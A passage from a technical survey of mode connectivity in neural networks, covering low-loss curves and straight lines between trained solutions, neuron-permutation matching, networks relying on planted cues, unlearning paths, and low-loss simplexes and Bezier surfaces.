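For CIFAR-10, N + 1 is 50,001, compared with 100,000 for the earlier condition. A fully connected first layer of that width has about 154 million weights. Random cropping increases the required width further, because every altered copy of an image counts as another example. The theorem also requires an activation function that never goes flat, such as the leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of turning them into zero.

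In return, the guarantee is much stronger than those above, because it connects any two solutions with no barrier, including solutions that training would never find. Nguyen also shows that N neurons can be too few in a two-layer network, using a determinant argument like the one for square linear networks. That counterexample needs as many linearly independent labels as hidden neurons. With ten output classes, it covers only networks with at most ten hidden neurons, so it is not evidence that ordinary classifiers need 50,001 hidden neurons.

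### Why wider SGD solutions have more to spare

Kuditipudi and colleagues assume dropout stability in their theorem. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020) derive it from the training process in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*. When SGD trains a very wide two-layer network in small steps, the neurons behave almost like independent samples from one distribution. The network's output is an average over the neurons, so averaging over only half of them gives nearly the same output.

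If all but M neurons are removed, the loss changes by at most the order of √(log M / M), regardless of the original width and input dimension. A path of seven segments, with a barrier of order √(log N / N), connects two SGD solutions with N neurons each. The two runs can use different data, starting distributions and numbers of steps. Going from 3,200 to 12,800 neurons cuts the bound on the barrier nearly in half.

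The theorem has strong conditions. SGD must see each example only once, and the constant in the bound grows exponentially with the cube of the total training time (step size times number of steps). In the version for deeper networks, the first and last layers must keep their random starting weights, and the width must be large compared with the input dimension.

The experiments go beyond these conditions and still support the trend. Shevchenko and Mondelli trained all layers and then removed half of the neurons from each hidden layer. At 12,800 neurons per layer, test error rose by 0.35 percentage points for a two-layer network on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it rose by 1 point for a three-layer network and by 3.6 points for a four-layer one, which is not small for such a wide network. The CIFAR-10 task was also easier than usual, because the inputs were features from a VGG-16 network pretrained on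 ImageNet.

### Solutions reached by AdamW and Muon

The optimiser also influences which solutions training reaches. If AdamW converges with weight decay λ (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. With Muon, no singular value of a weight matrix exceeds 1/λ. Zhang and colleagues ask whether two perfect solutions within one of these limits are connected by a path that stays within it.

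For two-layer ReLU networks, such a path provably exists if the hidden layer is wide enough. For Muon, 4P neurons suffice, where P is the number of different sets of training examples on which a ReLU neuron can be active. Neurons that are active on the same examples and have outgoing weights of the same sign can merge without exceeding the limit, which leaves at most 2P neurons in use and the rest idle. For AdamW, the required width is finite and depends on the data and λ, but the proof gives no simple formula.

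Loading the second network at full size beside the first could push a singular value above the limit. For the switch-over, Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the first network's incoming and outgoing weights by √(1−t) and the second's by √t. The two networks' contributions to the output then scale as 1−t and t, and the singular values stay within the limit.

P can grow as fast as the number of examples raised to the rank of the data, so for real images this condition is far stricter than N + 1. The theorem is useful because it constrains where the path goes.

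Solutions from different optimisers can be further apart. In a wide enough network they all lie in one connected set of perfect solutions, but strong weight decay can leave a gap between the part that satisfies AdamW's limit and the part that satisfies Muon's. With only two hidden neurons, the two parts can be completely disconnected. Zhang and colleagues show this with d pairs of inputs, x and −x, all labelled 1. In each pair, one neuron has to cover x and the other −x. Any path that changes this assignment for some pair must pass through a loss of at least 1/2, so there are 2ᵈ disconnected sets of solutions, or 2^(d−1) if solutions that differ only in the order of their neurons count as the same. For suitable inputs and weight decays, AdamW's limit allows only one of these sets and Muon's allows only a different one. Reordering the neurons doesn't remove the barrier but, as in the other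 small examples, the barrier depends on having no spare neurons.

They measured GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, trained on five text collections. They first reorder the second model's neurons and attention heads and rotate its internal coordinates to match the first, which leaves its outputs unchanged. After alignment, straight lines between models from the same optimiser still had average barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 in validation loss. A chain with one trained bend lowered them to between 0.01 and 0.06, so perplexity rises by at most about 6%.

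For a larger model, the loss on the path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution stayed between 3.48 and 3.55, with ends at 3.51 and 3.48. These are good results, but each path ends at the aligned copy of the second model, and the loss was not measured between that copy and the original. The theorems cover two-layer networks that fit their data perfectly, so they do not explain these results.

### Proved paths and trained curves

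The proofs explain why low-loss paths exist in wide networks much better than they explain why those paths can be so simple. Garipov and colleagues needed only a single bend, while the dropout construction needs dozens of segments. Every path proved this way also passes through networks in which half of each hidden layer is idle, and nothing in the objective of the curve search favours such networks. Dropout stability also can't explain the paths that Nguyen and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 networks, since those networks did not have it.

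Anokhin and Yarotsky (2020), in *Low-loss connection of weight vectors*, note that it is unclear how closely the theoretical paths match those found in experiments, and they propose a simpler path. If the neurons of two wide two-layer networks are independent samples from the same normal distribution with mean zero, then

φ(t) = cos(πt/2)·w₁ + sin(πt/2)·w₂

keeps that distribution for every t. In the limit of infinite width, the network's output therefore does not change along the path. This is a smooth arc, which a quadratic Bezier curve can follow closely, so it would explain a simple shape as well as a low loss.

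Real networks depart from this picture because their trained weights are not normally distributed. The arc is also much shorter, relative to the straight line, than the Bezier curves that Garipov and colleagues found. The proofs are consistent with the experiments on width, though. Most of the bounds shrink or disappear as layers get wider, and Garipov and colleagues found shorter and flatter curves in wider networks.

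## Straight lines, curves and networks that rely on different cues

The straight line between two separately trained networks usually crosses a high loss barrier, so the low-loss paths described so far have been curved. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two ways to obtain networks joined by a straight low-loss path. The two training runs can share their early steps, or one network's neurons can be reordered to match the other's.

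### Sharing the start of training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different batch orders and different random alterations of the images. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two trained networks' weights, and counted the line as flat if the highest error was less than 2 percentage points above the average error of the two networks.

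With k = 0, the copies share their random starting weights but no training. Only LeNet's error stayed nearly flat along the line between copies, rising by less than one point. For all the larger networks, the error on the line reached the level of random guessing. The table shows how much shared training each network needed before the test error stayed flat.

| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed |
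|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps (1.5%) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs (20%) |

In training error, ResNet-50 needed longer, and Inception-v3 did not reach a flat line for any k that they tried.

Copies that split late also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result. To check this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the ResNet-20 and VGG-16 experiments but trained each copy for a full-length run after the split. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the result depends on the state of the network at the split rather than the number of remaining steps.

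### Reordering the neurons

Even if two networks trained from different random starts learned exactly the same neurons, the neurons would almost certainly be in different positions, and averaging the weights would mix unrelated ones. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that this mismatch accounts for the whole loss barrier. If the networks are wide enough, the loss should stay flat along the straight line between any two typical SGD solutions after a suitable reordering of one network's neurons.

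Testing the conjecture requires finding the right order, and VGG-16 has about 10^35160 possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tried three search methods:

- Activation matching runs the training images through both networks and pairs the neurons whose outputs are most alike.
- Weight matching looks only at the weights and picks the order that brings the two networks closest together in weight space.
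- The third method trains the order itself to lower the loss at the midpoint of the line. It gave the best results but was by far the most expensive.

The two-neuron network from the first section has weights (2, −1, 3, 5) in one order and (−1, 2, 5, 3) in the other. Weight matching picks the neuron order that brings the two copies' weights closest together, which is the order with the largest sum of products of corresponding weights. Keeping the second copy's order gives −2 − 2 + 15 + 15 = 26. Swapping its neurons gives 4 + 1 + 9 + 25 = 39, so weight matching swaps them, and the two copies become identical.

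In a deeper network, reordering the units in one layer also changes the weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. Finding the best combination is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers. Ainsworth and colleagues instead choose the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeat this across the layers until nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

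All three methods removed the barrier between fully connected networks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained between VGG-16 or ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width, but it shrank as the layers got wider and reached zero for very wide ResNets. According to *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024), the ResNet-20 networks with no barrier were 32 times the usual width and had roughly 1,000 times as many weights. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67% but did not remove it.

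They also merged two ResNet-20 networks trained on different mixtures of CIFAR-100 classes. One was trained on 20% of the examples from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and the other on the reverse split. After reordering, an average of the two networks had lower test loss on all the classes than either network, but its accuracy was not higher.

### How well the conjecture has held up

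The version of the conjecture stated formally in *REPAIR* (2022) is too strong. In that version, one reordering of the first network's neurons, which depends on that network alone, works for every other solution. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that solutions would then be connected by chains of straight lines even before any reordering. The loss would stay flat along the straight lines from the reordered copy of w₁ to both w₁ and w₂, so a chain could run from w₁ to w₂ through that copy.

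By symmetry, training is equally likely to produce w₂ or any reordering of w₂, so an order chosen without looking at w₂ is no better than the original one. Taken literally, the formal statement would therefore imply that straight lines are usually flat with no reordering, which contradicts the barriers that Ainsworth and colleagues measured before matching. The evidence below concerns a weaker version, in which the order is chosen for each pair of networks, as in their matching methods.

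*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves that two sufficiently wide two-layer networks trained with SGD are linearly connected with high probability once their neurons are matched. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied a simplified setting where a two-layer network learns to imitate another network. They found that the loss barrier left after matching falls, rises and falls again as the width grows (double descent), so a trend measured at only a few widths can mislead.

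The evidence against it comes mostly from networks of ordinary size. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports a notable barrier between convolutional networks even after reordering, and suggests that SGD with a large learning rate finds solutions that differ by more than reordering.

Barriers that remain after a search do not refute the conjecture, because a search that tries a tiny fraction of 10^35160 orders may miss a good one. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for any realistically wide network. They construct a counterexample with solutions that no reordering connects linearly, but the conjecture doesn't cover these solutions because SGD would not normally find them.

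Some of the remaining barrier may come from averaging neurons that match imperfectly. As in the batch normalisation example, averaging two neurons that are not perfectly correlated shrinks the signal, and the shrinkage builds up from layer to layer. *REPAIR* calls this variance collapse and lowers the barrier further by rescaling the signals inside the averaged network. However, where the rescaling changes the weights, the repaired network no longer lies on the straight line.

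I think the conjecture is a good approximation for very wide classifiers but unproven for the networks people normally train. It is also a much stronger claim than mode connectivity, since simple curves often join ordinary-width networks that still have a barrier on the straight line between them after reordering.

### Rescaling and unbounded barriers

Zhao and colleagues prove that the barrier on a straight line can be arbitrarily high even when a zero-loss curve connects its ends. The proof uses the rescaling symmetry and takes only a few lines.

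Take a network with zero loss whose last two weight matrices are V and W, with a ReLU between them. Multiplying V by a positive number c and dividing W by c gives another solution with the same outputs. At the midpoint of the straight line between the two solutions, the matrices are

(1 + c)/2 · V and (1 + 1/c)/2 · W,

so the network's output is the correct output Y multiplied by

(1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4 = (2 + c + 1/c)/4.

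For c = 100 this factor is about 25.5, and the squared loss is about 600 times ‖Y‖². The loss grows without bound as c increases. However, gradually rescaling one solution into the other keeps the loss at zero along the whole path.

Reordering the neurons between V and W does not generally help. For large c, the rescaled copy of V dominates the midpoint in any order, so the output there still grows with c unless the order makes the dominant part cancel when W is applied. Zhao and colleagues assume this cancellation does not occur, and they do not allow reordering in other layers.

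The two networks in this proof compute exactly the same function, so a barrier on the straight line between two networks does not by itself show that they compute different functions. The result probably matters little for networks trained with the same recipe. A penalty on squared weights favours balanced layers, and the same paper proves that the barrier between rescaled copies stays bounded if the weights do. One can also rescale the layers to a common size before measuring the barrier.

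### Networks trained with an artificial cue

Two networks can do equally well on a dataset using different cues. If photographs of cows usually show grass, one classifier might recognise the animal and another the grass. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) asked whether low-loss paths join networks that differ in this way.

They planted a cue in the CIFAR-10 training images, a box of 3 × 3 pixels placed according to the correct label. A network can find the box much more easily than it can recognise a frog or a truck, so training favours the box. They trained some ResNet-18 classifiers on images with the cue, varying the share of images that had it, and others on the original images. They repeated the experiment with VGG-13 networks and with two other datasets. In one, the box's colour and position together gave the label of a CIFAR-100 image. In the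 other, called Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 image was joined to a picture of clothing that matched its class.

Mechanistic similarity is defined using changes to single attributes of the input, such as the position of the box or the object in the photograph. A network is invariant to a change if making that change at random does not raise the loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. The definition therefore covers which attributes affect a network's answers, but not its internal computation.

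Lubana and colleagues measured this with four versions of the test images:

- with the cue in the position that matches the label
- without the cue
- with the cue in a random position
- with the correct cue but a different photograph behind it

In the last version, the label that counts as correct is the one the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%, the same as random guessing.

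Quadratic Bezier curves, trained with the method of Garipov and colleagues, joined the networks that used the cue to the networks that did not. Straight lines did not join them, even after activation matching. This fits the proofs of connectivity for networks with spare neurons, which do not depend on how a solution reaches its answers. Lubana and colleagues cite a proof that requires only one more neuron per layer than the minimum for fitting the data, although it assumes a smooth activation function.

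Performance on the altered images necessarily changed along the curves, because the network at one end relies on the box, the network at the other end does not, and the network changes continuously in between. Even so, the loss on the data used to train the curve showed no barrier. A curve trained on images with the cue has low loss on such images but can do badly when the box moves to a random position.

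The paper shows results along the curves only as plots, but it tabulates the accuracy, in percent, of four related ResNet-18 networks on the four versions of CIFAR-10. The table shows how large the difference in behaviour can be. Three of the networks were first trained on data with the cue in 60% of the images, then on 2,500 images without it. The fourth was trained only on those 2,500 images.

| Network | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, different photo |
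|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on clean images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |
| Fine-tuned, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Fine-tuned, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The network in the first row scores nearly the same in the first three columns, which shows that it ignores the box. The network in the second row can recognise objects when there is no box, but follows the box when there is one. Accuracy on clean images would not reveal this.

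### Does a straight-line barrier reveal different cues?

In another experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with the box cue, then fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the loss on images with the cue stayed flat along the straight line between the network before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, the line had a loss barrier and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the box. A barrier also appeared, even with a small learning rate, when every original training image had contained the cue. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a network had learned nothing useful about the objects, so fine-tuning had to change what it relied on.

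From this they conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no straight line connects their solutions, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering. They also use the idea to design a fine-tuning method, whose result is in the last row of the table. The method adds two terms to the usual loss on clean images. A barrier term pushes the loss at random points on the straight line to the old solution towards 1, and an invariance term makes the network's internal responses to each class similar with and without the cue.

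With the barrier term but no invariance term, accuracy with a randomly placed cue was 68.8%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary fine-tuning at the same initial learning rate. This is good evidence that forcing a barrier can change the cue a network uses, but the barrier doesn't determine what replaces the old behaviour. On Dominoes, the network trained without the invariance term scored 74.2% with no cue and 40.4% with the correct one, so it had learned to avoid the label that the cue indicates.

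The theoretical support for the conjecture is weaker than it looks. Lubana and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

and two solutions that fit the data perfectly. Along the straight line between them, each neuron's contribution is a convex function of t. If the loss is zero all along the line, the sum of these functions is constant, which is possible only if each of them is linear in t. A ReLU's output bends where the neuron switches on or off, so no neuron can switch for any training example. The two networks must therefore have neurons that are active on the same examples.

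They then argue that networks relying on cues of different complexity have different activity patterns, so no flat line can join them. This is the converse of the conjecture, which is that a barrier implies different cues, or equivalently that networks relying on the same cues always have a flat line between them once symmetries are removed. The ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width may be a problem for the conjecture, because they learned from the same images and still had a barrier after matching. Either the search missed a good order, the networks rely on different cues that nobody has identified, or the conjecture is false.

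### Text classifiers that generalise differently

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found a similar pattern without planting any cue. They fine-tuned many copies of a pretrained language model on text classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some pairs had large loss barriers between them, although the loss usually stays flat along the straight line between copies of one pretrained model, as Qin and colleagues found for T5. The classifiers fell into clusters, with flat lines within each cluster and barriers between clusters.

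The clusters also generalised differently. On test sentences designed to expose shortcuts, one cluster behaved as if it ignored word order. A classifier that only compares words would conclude that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the actor paid the doctor". Another cluster relied on simple rules about sentence structure.

All the classifiers started from the same pretrained weights, so differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain these barriers. This result therefore complements the image experiments, where a failed search for matching neurons could always be the explanation. The cause is less clear here, however, because the diagnostic sentences are not copies of the original examples with a single attribute changed.

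### Paths between models that have unlearned something

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some training examples, the forget set, while keeping what the model learned from the rest, the retain set. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri look for quadratic Bezier curves between two models that have unlearned the same examples. The loss along the curve must stay low on the retain set and high on the forget set. Both unlearned models start from the same trained model, so such a curve is less surprising than one between networks trained from different random initializations.

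Cheng and Amiri found smooth curves in many cases, and some unlearning methods kept good performance at all 16 points measured. For other methods, smooth curves joined models that had unlearned badly. They also report that the curves became smoother with larger language models and larger forget sets, even as unlearning quality got worse. A smooth curve between two unlearned models is therefore not a sign that unlearning worked.

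The clearest parallel to the box experiment is a curve between two language models that had to forget a collection of news articles. Scores for reproducing the articles, knowing their content and knowing the retained material hardly changed along the curve. The privacy score, which measures how well an attacker can tell that the articles were in the training data, varied between +100 and −100. The ideal score is zero, so models that scored about the same on the other three measures differed greatly in what they leaked.

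In most experiments the two networks differed only in their random seeds, and the maximum barrier on the forget-set measures averaged 3.0. It rose to 8.8 when only one network had received its examples in a planned order (curriculum learning), and to 8.1 when only one used a second-order optimiser, which uses the curvature of the loss. The search found no good quadratic curve between these networks. Cheng and Amiri conclude that they probably lie in disconnected basins, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

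They also measured forgetting along straight lines from the original model to an unlearned one. The model first stopped reproducing the text word for word, and lost the underlying knowledge only closer to the unlearned end. This suggests that stopping unlearning early may keep the model from reciting the text without removing what it knows about it.

Finally, they drew straight lines between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set. The forgetting measures did not change smoothly along most of these lines. The exception was negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as dispreferred. They take this as evidence that most unlearning methods work by a different mechanism from retraining. That inference relies on the conjecture of Lubana and colleagues, however, and the paper describes interpolating without reordering neurons. Directly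 comparing the models' behaviour on altered inputs would be more convincing.

### Flat loss when two cues agree

Two networks can rely on different cues even when the path between them is perfectly flat, as a model with two weights shows. Let the output be ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ stands for the box and x₂ for the object. In every training example x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the target is 1, so the squared-error loss is (a + b − 1)². The solution (1, 0) uses only the box, and (0, 1) uses only the object. The loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between them, because a + b = 1 at every point.

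The straight line between them is (1 − t, t), and the training loss is zero everywhere on it. If we remove the box by setting x₁ to 0 while the target stays 1, the output becomes t, so the loss is (1 − t)², which falls from 1 at the first solution to 0 at the second. All the models on the line fit the training data equally well, but their outputs differ when the two inputs disagree.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models, but argue that it is unlikely to arise between trained networks when the cues differ in complexity. It does not contradict their conjecture, which concerns only pairs with a barrier. But it shows that two networks joined by a flat straight line may still rely on different cues. A flat curve is even weaker evidence that they rely on the same cues, because the search found such curves between networks that plainly relied on different ones.

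A flat curve shows that both networks belong to one connected set of solutions for the data used to measure the loss. They may still disagree on a photograph with the box in the wrong place, and testing this requires images in which the cues conflict.

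## From single curves to connected surfaces and volumes

Each successful search returns a single curve, which doesn't show how wide the surrounding low-loss region is. The curve could run through a thin tunnel between solutions or follow an arbitrary route across one wide low-loss region. Counting the conditions that a perfect solution must meet favours the wide region.

### Counting the free directions

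To fit d training examples exactly, with one target number each, a network's n weights must satisfy d equations. Each equation normally removes one dimension, just as one equation in ordinary space leaves a surface and two leave a curve. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves for squared loss and smooth activation functions that if n is larger than d, the perfect solutions form a smooth set of n − d dimensions, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. The set can be empty, because some networks cannot fit their data. With ℓ target numbers per example, the dimension is n − ℓd.

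The two-neuron ReLU network that must output 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1 has four weights and two examples, so the count gives two dimensions. This is easy to check. If the first neuron handles x = 1, its incoming weight can be any positive number p, and its outgoing weight must then be 1/p. If the second handles x = −1, its incoming weight can be any negative number −q, and its outgoing weight must be 1/q. The two free numbers p and q describe every solution of this kind. (ReLU is not smooth, but neither neuron sits at its kink in these solutions.)

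The solutions in which the neurons have swapped roles also form a two-dimensional set, and no zero-loss path joins the two sets. The dimension count gives the number of directions in which one can move away from a solution, but not which other solutions those moves can reach. Even a solution set with many more dimensions can be disconnected. One of the square linear networks whose solution sets Zhao and colleagues counted has two layers, with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 100 outputs. It has 20,000 weights and 100 examples with 100 targets each, so its perfect solutions form a 10,000-dimensional set, which still has two separate pieces. Cooper's later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), describes the set of global minima as smooth but "possibly disconnected".

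*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) considers a network with only one zero-loss solution, up to reordering of its neurons. The reordered copies of this solution are isolated points, but adding one neuron to each layer is enough to join them into a single connected zero-loss set.

Practical classifiers have many free directions. A network with a million weights, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with ten outputs, has to meet 500,000 conditions, one for each output on each image, which leaves half a million free directions. Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero, but we can instead require each example's loss to stay the same. This sets one condition per example, as in the count in *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026), and leaves at least 950,000 free directions. A penalty on squared weights usually changes along these directions, so the total loss with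 the penalty is only nearly constant.

### How far the flat directions reach

The count holds only very close to a solution. To learn how far the flat directions extend, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (*Flat oceans*, 2026) looked for convex regions around a trained network where its outputs on the training data stay almost constant.

Some of these regions are easy to explain. If a pixel is black (zero) in every training image, the weights that multiply it can take any value without changing the training loss. More generally, a change to a layer's weights doesn't affect the training loss if multiplying the change by any input the layer receives from the training data gives zero. The weights of a ReLU neuron can vary even more freely, because they affect the loss only on examples that activate the neuron, as long as the change doesn't activate it on others.

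In handwritten-digit classifiers with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, such harmless changes made up 16–64% of the dimensions of the second and third layers' weights late in training. In a network of width 64, the median distance the weights could move in these directions was about 300 times the distance in random directions. The low-loss region around a single solution is therefore wide in at least some directions. But much of this freedom comes from weights that the training data doesn't constrain, and it is little evidence of whether the region extends to another solution.

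### Simplexes that join several solutions

A simplex is the simplest solid shape in each dimension: a segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron and so on, always with one more vertex than it has dimensions. Every point in it is a weighted average of the vertices. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, built low-loss regions by gluing simplexes together at shared vertices:

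1. Train several networks separately. Their weights are fixed vertices.
2. Add a connecting point, which starts at the average of the vertices found so far.
3. At each step, draw five networks at random from the shape and move the new point to lower their average loss minus λ·log V, where V is the total volume of the shape and λ is a small constant.
4. Fix the point and add the next one.

Without the volume term, a new vertex could stay on the line or plane through the earlier vertices, where the networks already have low loss, and add no volume. The term prevents this because −log V grows without limit as V approaches zero, which pushes the vertex outwards. Benton and colleagues needed only a tiny λ, and test accuracy hardly depended on its value.

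Two solutions and one connecting point form the familiar chain with one bend. Benton and colleagues placed three connecting points between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, forming two tetrahedra that share a triangle. Any point of that triangle can serve as the bend of a low-loss chain. They also joined four solutions through three shared points on CIFAR-100, and seven solutions through nine points and twelve simplexes on CIFAR-10.

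To estimate the dimension, they kept adding connecting points between two VGG-16 networks. The volume peaked at about 10⁵, then fell to about 10⁻⁴ when they added the eleventh point. A simplex's volume is its base times its height, divided by its dimension, so a fall this large means the eleventh point lay almost in the flat space through the others. They conclude that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions.

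Ten is probably a large underestimate. VGG-16's convolutional layers have more than 4,000 channels, and rescaling any one of them gives a curved direction along which the outputs never change. Each new point also starts with zero volume, so the collapse could be due to the short search, 20 epochs per point. The test of low loss was also fairly light. Benton and colleagues sampled 25 networks from each shape and found that all had training accuracy above 98%, but 25 samples would miss a bad region covering a tenth of the volume about 7% of the time.

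The same search did much worse on a large image transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Starting from a single solution, it found a low-loss tetrahedron with a volume of about 10⁻²¹. A regular tetrahedron of that volume has edges about 2 × 10⁻⁷ long. Benton and colleagues attribute the poor result to unstable training.

Networks that share their early training spread across many more dimensions. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained over 300 copies of LeNet that split from one run late enough for their average to outperform the individual copies. The copies spread into about as many dimensions as their number allows, with no sign of a limit. Independent batch noise would push each copy in its own direction anyway, so it is more notable that the average of all the copies still works.

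### Surfaces with four trained corners

Simplexes are flat, so a low-loss simplex can't contain two solutions with a barrier on the line between them. Ren, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Revisiting Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks with Bezier Surface*, confirmed this with three VGG-16 networks trained from different random starts. Most networks on the flat triangle between them had low accuracy, because the triangle's edges are straight lines that cross barriers.

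Their alternative bends the surface. It uses a 3 × 3 grid of networks θᵢⱼ, with i and j running from 0 to 2:

φ(u, v) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Bᵢ(u)·Bⱼ(v)·θᵢⱼ, for u and v from 0 to 1,

where B₀(u) = (1−u)², B₁(u) = 2u(1−u) and B₂(u) = u² are the coefficients of a quadratic Bezier curve. The four corners are separately trained networks and stay fixed, while the search moves the other five points. In the middle of the surface, the corners together contribute a quarter of the weights and the five trained points the rest.

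The search first trains two opposite edges, each an ordinary Bezier curve between two corners, and then draws random values of u and v to train all five points together. Ren and colleagues report accuracy on images held out from training, in percent:

| Network | Dataset | Average of the corners | Average over the surface | Best point on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.7 |
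| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 90.9 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 70.0 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet | 50.7 | 47.4 | 51.1 |

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, networks on the surface perform as well as those at its corners. The averages for the vision transformer and Tiny-ImageNet are 3 to 5 points below their corners, and the worst points must be lower still. The last column is biased in the method's favor, because it compares the best of many networks with the average of four.

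Averaging the predictions of networks spread over the ResNet-18 surface gave 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90.1% for an ensemble of the four corners. This comparison also needs caution, because the corners average 90.1% individually, so by these figures combining four independent networks gained nothing. Such ensembles normally gain accuracy, as they did for Garipov and colleagues.

Flat surfaces did work when the four corners were networks from epochs 160, 180, 200 and 220 of one training run. A low-loss straight line connected every pair. The centre was slightly better than the corners, although low loss on the lines does not guarantee low loss inside the surface.

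### The length and width of tunnels

Dold, Kobialka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* that only a small part of the space spanned by the control points has low loss, although surfaces and volumes can give the impression that all of it does. In the two-weight example from the section on Bezier curves, the loss never exceeds 0.00024 on the curve with its control point at (0.75, 0.75), but it is 0.19 at the control point itself.

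They therefore describe the low-loss region as a tunnel that follows a trained Bezier curve and extends in the directions perpendicular to it. A curve with K + 1 control points spans K dimensions, so the tunnel has K − 1 perpendicular directions. They train the curve's endpoints along with its other control points so, as in the LoRA experiments, the path does not join two given solutions.

Dold and colleagues found that the length of such a path depends heavily on how long training runs, so it may not reflect the size of the valley. Once the loss stops falling, the gradients are mostly noise and the control points drift randomly. A random walk of n steps covers a distance proportional to √n, so the curve should lengthen at that rate. On a small synthetic task, the loss levelled off after about 500 epochs, and from about 2,000 epochs the length grew roughly as √n. Strong weight decay stopped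 the growth and in extreme cases made the curve collapse.

The search averages the loss over t, which differs from averaging over the curve's length because the curve's speed varies. A reweighting makes it possible to train on the length average instead, but this made a negligible difference in experiments on handwritten digits.

If every control point lists its weights in increasing order, every network on the curve does too, because an average of increasing lists is increasing. A thin enough tube around the curve then contains no two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. In practice, sorting each layer's biases to remove this reordering symmetry made almost no difference, which suggests that the variety along an ordinary trained path does not come from reordered copies of one network.

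### One centre for many solutions

Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, asked whether low-loss straight lines can connect a single network, the centre, to many solutions. To train the centre θ, they picked a solution at random, sampled points on the line from θ to it, and lowered the loss at those points. They trained five networks with Adam for each design below. The table shows the highest training loss between two solutions, averaged over the ten pairs.

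| Network | Dataset | Straight line | Two segments through the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | MNIST | 1.25 | 0.0011 |
| VGG-16 | MNIST | 16.91 | 0.00003 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 6.21 | 0.0050 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 0.010 |

In a further experiment with two solutions per design, they added a penalty on the distance from the centre to the solutions. The resulting paths were only 0.1% to 5.1% longer than the straight line, whereas the curve that Garipov and colleagues found between VGG-16 networks was 55% longer. Path lengths from an ordinary search are therefore a poor guide to the length of the shortest route. By Pythagoras' theorem, a path 5.1% longer than the straight line strays from it by at most about a sixth of the distance between the ends, so low-loss networks lie surprisingly close to the very high-loss ones on the line.

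The theory behind the star shape uses a small network that learns to imitate M fixed neurons. In a perfect solution, each learned neuron is either zero or a share of exactly one target neuron, and the shares of each target add up to 1. A straight line between two perfect solutions keeps the loss at zero only if no learned neuron is a share of one target in the first solution and of a different target in the second.

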